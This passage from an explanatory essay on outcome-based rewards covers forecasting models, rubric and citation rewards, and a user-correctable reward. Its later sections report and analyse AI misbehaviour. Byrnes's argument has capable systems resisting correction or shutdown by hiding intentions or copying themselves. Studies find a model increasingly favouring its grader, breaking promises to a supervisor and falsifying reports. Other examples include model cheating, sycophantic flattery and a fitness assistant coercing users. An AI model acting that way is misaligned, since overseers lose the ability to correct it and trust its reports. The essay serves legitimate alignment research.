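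On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best model scored 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

One version became severely overconfident, even though the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. The training algorithm caused this. It compares several answers to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose the true chance is 70 per cent and the model's answers cluster around 90. Raising the forecast by one point improves the score by about 0.002 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.018 if it doesn't. When these changes are weighted by their 70 and 30 per cent chances, the downward push is stronger,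 so the forecast should move back towards 70. Dividing by the spread makes both pushes equally large. Because the upward push occurs more often, the forecast climbs towards 100 per cent.

With the division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between options.

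The Thinking Machines study used about 10,000 past questions and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. Other software gathered the evidence for each question before training began, so the model did not learn how to search for it. Without that evidence and some specialised forecasting tools, training raised the score by only 3 points instead of 7.

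Ye and colleagues restored search to training with an archive that shows the model only articles published by a given date. The model forecasts each event on several dates, and every forecast is scored against the eventual result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, and training on several dates worked better than training on one. The extra tasks are less informative than extra events would be, because a surprising result affects all the forecasts for that event. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) found that scores on archived questions were consistent with scores on live ones, which is some evidence that replayed tests resemble real forecasting.

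### Rewarding the reasoning instead

A badly reasoned forecast can still score well. If an event with a 10 per cent chance happens, a model that answered 90 per cent has a squared error of 0.01, while a model that correctly answered 10 per cent has a squared error of 0.81. Over many questions, the model with the correct probabilities has the lower average error, but each lucky guess temporarily reinforces the reasoning behind it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single result can teach a model to produce reasoning that only rationalises the outcome.

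Averaging over similar cases is one way to reduce the effect of luck on the reward. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model based on who won the game failed, but using how often teams in the same situation had previously won worked much better, and the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. However, a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score. A reward for matching a group's average gives the model no incentive to use details that distinguish one game from the others in the group.

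The other approach scores the model's reasoning rather than the result. The company UniPat AI does this in *Echo*, a forecasting system unrelated to the workspace study of the same name. Echo uses a rubric to rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 on points such as whether the model identified specific causes and combined them sensibly. Language models write candidate rubrics, and the system refines them until ranking forecasters by rubric score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by results. Outcomes influence the choice of rubric, but each reward is still a judgement of the reasoning made without using the result.

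Matching a ranking is a fairly weak test of a rubric. If the search used a ranking of 12 models, the number on UniPat's leaderboard, about one in 40 worthless rubrics would reach a rank correlation of 0.59 by chance, and an automated search can try many rubrics. The trained model came first on UniPat's leaderboard in March 2026 with 1,034.2 points, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1,032.2.

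In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically summarizes its evidence and current forecast, then starts a new stage of research from that summary. Another language model grades each stage on its searches, use of evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. A stage that contains invented facts or another serious violation receives −1, whatever its other merits.

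The researchers justify ignoring outcomes with an analysis of 150 forecasting attempts on 30 questions. Attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. This supports their claim that bad reasoning can't be detected from results. It also leaves it unclear why removing such errors should improve forecasts, though 30 questions are too few to settle this.

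Their best model improved, and the next table shows where the gains came from. The first set of results covers 126 Polymarket questions, and the second covers 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark.

| Version of the model | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With summaries, no training | 0.193 | Not tested |
| After imitating examples of good summaries | 0.162 | 0.192 |
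| After training on rubric rewards | 0.147 | 0.151 |

Rubric rewards account for a fifth of the total gain on the Polymarket questions but most of it on ForecastBench. The final model beat GPT-5.5 on both sets, though the market price, at 0.134, was still better on the Polymarket questions. The comparison did not include the same model trained on outcomes, so the results show that rubric rewards can help, but not that they work better than rewards from real outcomes.

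| Source of the reward | Wait | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Live results (Han and colleagues) | One day | Slower events and results published late |
| Stored results (Turtel and colleagues, Thinking Machines, Ye and colleagues) | None | Protection against leakage, and any event from before the model's training data ended |
| Average of similar past results (Singh and colleagues) | None | Whatever distinguishes one case from its group |
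| Rubric (*Echo*, Chai and colleagues) | None | A direct link between each reward and what happened |

### Citations as a reward

Papers cite the earlier work they use, so citations give scientific research a public record of later events. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this record as a reward. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers by field and publication date. For each pair, a model called Scientific Judge read both papers' titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 for picking the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise.

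The researchers showed each test pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Training raised the larger Judge's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, compared with 81.6 for GPT-5.4. On papers from 2025, all newer than the training data, it reached 83.1 per cent. Both of the main versions also improved on pairs linked to the same academic, so the Judge wasn't just recognising famous authors or universities.

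A second model, Scientific Thinker, learned to propose new research ideas. It wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, a smaller version of the Judge compared them in pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models preferred the larger Thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. But a Thinker trained with an untrained Judge won 73.0 per cent of such comparisons, so training the Judge on citations added only 8.5 percentage points.

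A citation is a measured consequence of publishing a paper, so it is a grounded reward if the goal is to influence other researchers. It is a much weaker measure of whether the work is correct or useful. For example, the critique by Leeman and colleagues that disputed A-Lab's discoveries adds to the citation count of the paper it criticises. Papers in popular fields also have more potential readers, a problem that Tong and colleagues reduced by matching papers by field. They acknowledge the further problem of delay, since a sound result that nobody needs for ten years will look like a failure until then.

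The other tests also suggest that the Judge learned the community's opinion. Its original training, without further training on these tasks, made it better at predicting which paper would get higher review scores at a machine-learning conference and which would attract more attention online. All three measures record how people reacted to a paper, not whether anyone could reproduce the result. The Judge couldn't check that either, because it read only the title and abstract. Expert opinion carries information about scientific value, so the Judge may still help readers decide what to read first.

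The Thinker's reward is even further from a measured outcome. Nobody carried out its ideas, so none were tested or cited. The Judge also received no new citation data while the Thinker was being trained on its judgments. In the AI experiments by Lin and colleagues, a predictor used this way became worse than chance without regular correction.

### From tomorrow's weather to a patient's survival

FutureWorld made eight rounds of updates in eight days. If each result took two years, eight rounds in a row would take 16 years. Developers could overlap the rounds by having the model make new forecasts every day. After two years, results would arrive daily, but each would score a forecast made by a two-year-old version of the model. Learning from them would require importance weighting, which is unreliable if the model has changed a lot.

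If the task is only to predict, using outcomes already on record avoids this wait. A hospital could train a model now to forecast five-year survival from charts written in 2020, as long as the model's input included nothing written later. This works because a forecast does not change the outcome, so once the outcome is known, a program can score any forecast of it, including those that no model made at the time. Because treatment does affect the outcome, the record of a patient who received less fluid and survived does not show whether that patient would have survived with more.

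A model can therefore forecast well and still lead to the wrong treatment. In the earlier example of families who stopped treatment, 60 per cent of the patients given a vasopressor survived, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, although the drug had no effect. A model that forecasts 60 per cent survival with the drug and 40 per cent without it gets an average Brier score of 0.24, while one that forecasts 48 per cent for everyone gets 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the first model gets the higher reward, but a doctor who used its forecasts to choose treatments would give everyone a useless drug.

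Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict when people act on them. Suppose a model gives a patient a 5 per cent chance of survival, the doctors therefore stop treatment, and the patient dies. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect, even if the patient would have had a 50 per cent chance of survival with full treatment.

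## Whether measured outcomes make a safe objective

A forecast can affect what happens to a patient only if somebody acts on it. Silver and Sutton describe systems that act on their own over months or years, with heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide levels as their reward. These systems have many more ways to change those measurements than a forecasting system does, including ways their users would hate.

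### A reward that the user can correct

Silver and Sutton accept that a system built to maximise one fixed signal could not serve whatever goal a user has, so they propose learning the reward. A neural network would calculate it from the system's exchanges with the user and its measurements of the world. The network might use heart rate, sleep duration and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use these reports to adjust the network.

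The result is one optimisation problem inside another. If w stands for the network's adjustable parameters and r_w for the reward it calculates, then

lower level: π_w = the policy with the highest average return under r_w

upper level: w = the parameters whose policy π_w gets the best user feedback

Suppose the network at first rewards an extra hour of sleep as much as an extra 2,000 steps. The assistant learns to suggest late-evening walks, so steps go up, sleep goes down and the user complains of being tired. The upper level then gives sleep more weight, and the assistant keeps learning from the corrected reward. A few complaints can change how the network scores thousands of measurements, which is why Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

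They add in a footnote that one can also view the user's feedback as the system's single overall objective, with the measured signals as a means to it. This feedback is grounded because users give it after living with the advice. But if the goal is health, satisfaction is only a surrogate, because people notice sore knees within a day but may never notice narrowing arteries.

Feedback from one person also accumulates slowly. Suppose a user is asked each week whether they are satisfied, and a better set of weights would raise the share of yes answers from 70 to 80 per cent. By the sample-size formula for the fluid trial, telling the two sets of weights apart takes about 330 answers under each, which one user would need more than twelve years to give. A company could get enough answers in a week by pooling a thousand users, but the reward would then suit the average user. Loud complaints would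 reveal large harms much faster than weekly answers reveal small improvements.

Silver and Sutton warn that systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves give people fewer opportunities to step in, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also argue that a system that keeps learning can adapt to broken equipment or a pandemic, and can change course when it detects that people are worried or distressed. They expect developers to correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as managers revise a target when they see staff gaming it, though they say this does not guarantee perfect alignment. However, such correction depends on the opportunities to step in that they expect to become rarer.

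### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning systems safe goals, objected to the proposal in April 2025. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that plans well enough will find plans that earn high reward, including ones its designers never imagined.
2. For every reward the network could build from measurable signals, some of those plans are terrible for people.
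3. User feedback only selects among these rewards, so it cannot arrive at a safe one.
4. A very capable system will foresee correction or shutdown as an obstacle and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere.

If Byrnes is right, the method will produce better and better products until the systems become capable enough to resist correction, and then it will fail irreversibly. He compares the space of possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, where a clever method for choosing where to stand doesn't help. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write one.

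The argument rests mostly on the claim that every available reward is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the claim does not hold for limited optimisation, with a guarantee for policies that stay close to existing practice. But such policies would miss most of the discoveries that Silver and Sutton want.

### Testing the objection on the fitness assistant

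The fitness example shows which failures user feedback could catch. The last row resembles Byrnes's own scenario, in which a system forces its user to exercise forever under threat of death.

| What the assistant does | What improves | Effect on health | Would feedback correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests walks late at night | Steps | Lost sleep | Yes, probably within days |
| Suggests a drug that slows the heart | Resting heart rate | No gain in fitness, possible side effects | Only if the user notices side effects |
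| Suggests wearing the tracker only on good days | All three averages | None | Unlikely, because the user sees progress |
| Sets easy targets and praises the user for meeting them | Satisfaction | None | No, because the feedback itself has improved |
| Coerces the user, or takes over the feedback channel | Everything | Severe harm | No |

Feedback can also make a good reward worse. Suppose people who do hard interval training rate their week 3 out of 5, and people who take gentle strolls rate their week 4, although hard training does more for the heart. The upper level will then reduce the weight on hard training, through the same mechanism that fixed the late-night walks.

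Which rows of the table apply to a system depends on what it can do. The Oralytics algorithm can only send a prompt or withhold it, so it cannot hide from its designers. The simulated glucose and epidemic controllers showed that a system can game its reward without broad powers, but it needs such powers to resist correction. Byrnes's full argument therefore applies to the autonomous agents that Silver and Sutton describe, but hardly at all to the health programmes now running.

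### Whether developers can patch gaming as they find it

In the discussion that followed, one commenter leaned towards thinking that developers will have to solve reward gaming anyway before AI can reach extreme capabilities, so the tools for safety would be developed by the time they were needed. Byrnes agreed that patching works for now. When a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the course, programmers could add waypoints to the reward. He also guessed that AI companies would soon fix the lying and cheating of models like OpenAI's o3 without any new ideas. But he worries about later systems, because a patch comes after the failure, which is too late if the failure is a system copying itself out of its developers' control.

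He may have been too optimistic about the near term. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Better detection could partly explain this, but cheating had clearly continued despite more than a year of patching.

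Another exchange concerned whether a trained system would pursue its reward. People learn from pleasure and pain, yet many refuse an addictive drug they know they would enjoy. Byrnes accepts the comparison. A planning system judges plans with its learned value function, which can rate a plan as bad even when it would earn a high reward, so a fitness assistant might never tamper with the tracker. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a person who refuses the drug is protecting their present goals from being changed by a reward, and a system that protected its goals this way would resist its designers' corrections.

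The commenter replied that a slightly smarter system would focus on the wire behind its reward button instead of the button itself. The commenter concluded that concern for the real world must come from something other than the system's own reinforcement learning, such as imitating people. Byrnes answered that a system that values the button being pressed has no reason to cut the wire. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

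Designers could also set a shorter-term goal, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes concedes that this might remove much of the motive for elaborate schemes, but says it also removes the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Some health programmes have already accepted that tradeoff, including Oralytics, which was designed to consider only the next brushing.

### A model that increasingly sided with its grader

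Højmark and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by studying language models. Most such training uses a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's answers. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

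The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = rate of style A when the grader wants A and users want B − rate of style A when the grader wants B and users want A

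A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the other party's. Putting the preferences in documents instead of the prompt makes the model less likely to recognise a test. The other party needs an opposing preference because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

They applied this to four stages of one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages. The gaps among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about.

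Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

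The method passed some checks, mostly identifying the right party in models trained to please a known one, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. In a model that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tasks, the average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. But the growth during the o3 run was clear in only some of the coding tests and mixed in others, and one run cannot show what reinforcement learning does in general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made the same comparison on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, so it is fairly weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with a grader produces reward-seeking.

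The amount of variety in training might explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

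Training on many kinds of tasks can favor reward-seeking over habits that each work on only one kind. Suppose each training task multiplies the weight of any strategy that succeeds on it by 1.01. Reward-seeking succeeds on every task but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. After 1,000 tasks of the same kind, reward-seeking and the habit that works on that kind have grown equally, so reward-seeking is still a thousandth as common. If the 1,000 tasks are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds, each habit succeeds only ten times, and reward-seeking ends up about 19 times as common as any one habit.

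### From graders to sensors

Rewards based on death records or tensile tests could be safer than rewards from a coding grader. The o3 versions searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A system that only gives advice has no grader to read, and it can change a survival rate only through what happens to patients, unless it also has access to the hospital's database. When outcomes arrive late, the system also receives fewer rewards, which should put less pressure on it to learn how its reward works.

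However, a health assistant would probably start from a language model already trained on a huge number of graded coding and mathematics problems, so any habit of working out what the grader rewards could form before the first patient outcome arrived. The user-guided proposal might strengthen that habit, because it gives the system a different reward for each user and goal. Encouraging exercise earns reward only with users who have fitness goals, whereas working out what the reward network currently measures, and raising it, earns reward with every user. If Apollo Research's prediction applies here, the flexibility that Silver and Sutton offer as a safeguard would favour reward-seeking.

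More accurate measurement would not remove the risk entirely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same experiments, points out that even with a perfect grader, a model might behave badly where it isn't graded. Medicine has many such settings, including hospitals that never report back on the patients transferred to them.

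All of this is inference, because the experiments used coding and office-style tasks with automated graders. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on a system trained on physical outcomes, though the test would not require waiting for new outcomes. Researchers could give one copy of a health assistant documents saying that its reward comes from a step counter, while doctors care about a treadmill test. They could swap the two measures in a second copy's documents and compare the advice. If both copies gave advice that followed the doctors' preference, that would be real evidence against Byrnes.

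### Errors that only an outcome can reveal

Human ratings can be gamed too. The newsletter article *Reinforcement Learning 101* reports that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because the model had become so agreeable that it endorsed wrong answers and flattered its users. Praise raises a satisfaction score but doesn't improve a treadmill time, which is a good reason to prefer measurements. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton, though, because the upper level of their proposal is user satisfaction.

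Measured outcomes can also expose mistakes that every rater shares. A panel of heart specialists in the mid-1980s would probably have approved of the drugs that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later found to be deadly. Asking more panels would not have revealed the error, but the trial did so by counting deaths.

The trial could do this because no one had trained the treatment policy to reduce deaths. Designers can do the same by keeping one good outcome measure out of the reward, as laboratories do with a held-out assay. A fitness assistant could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps while its users take a treadmill test once a year. If the three signals keep improving and the treadmill results don't, the reward no longer tracks fitness. But if designers then retrain the assistant until the treadmill results improve, the test becomes part of the reward, and they will need another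 measurement to check the reward.
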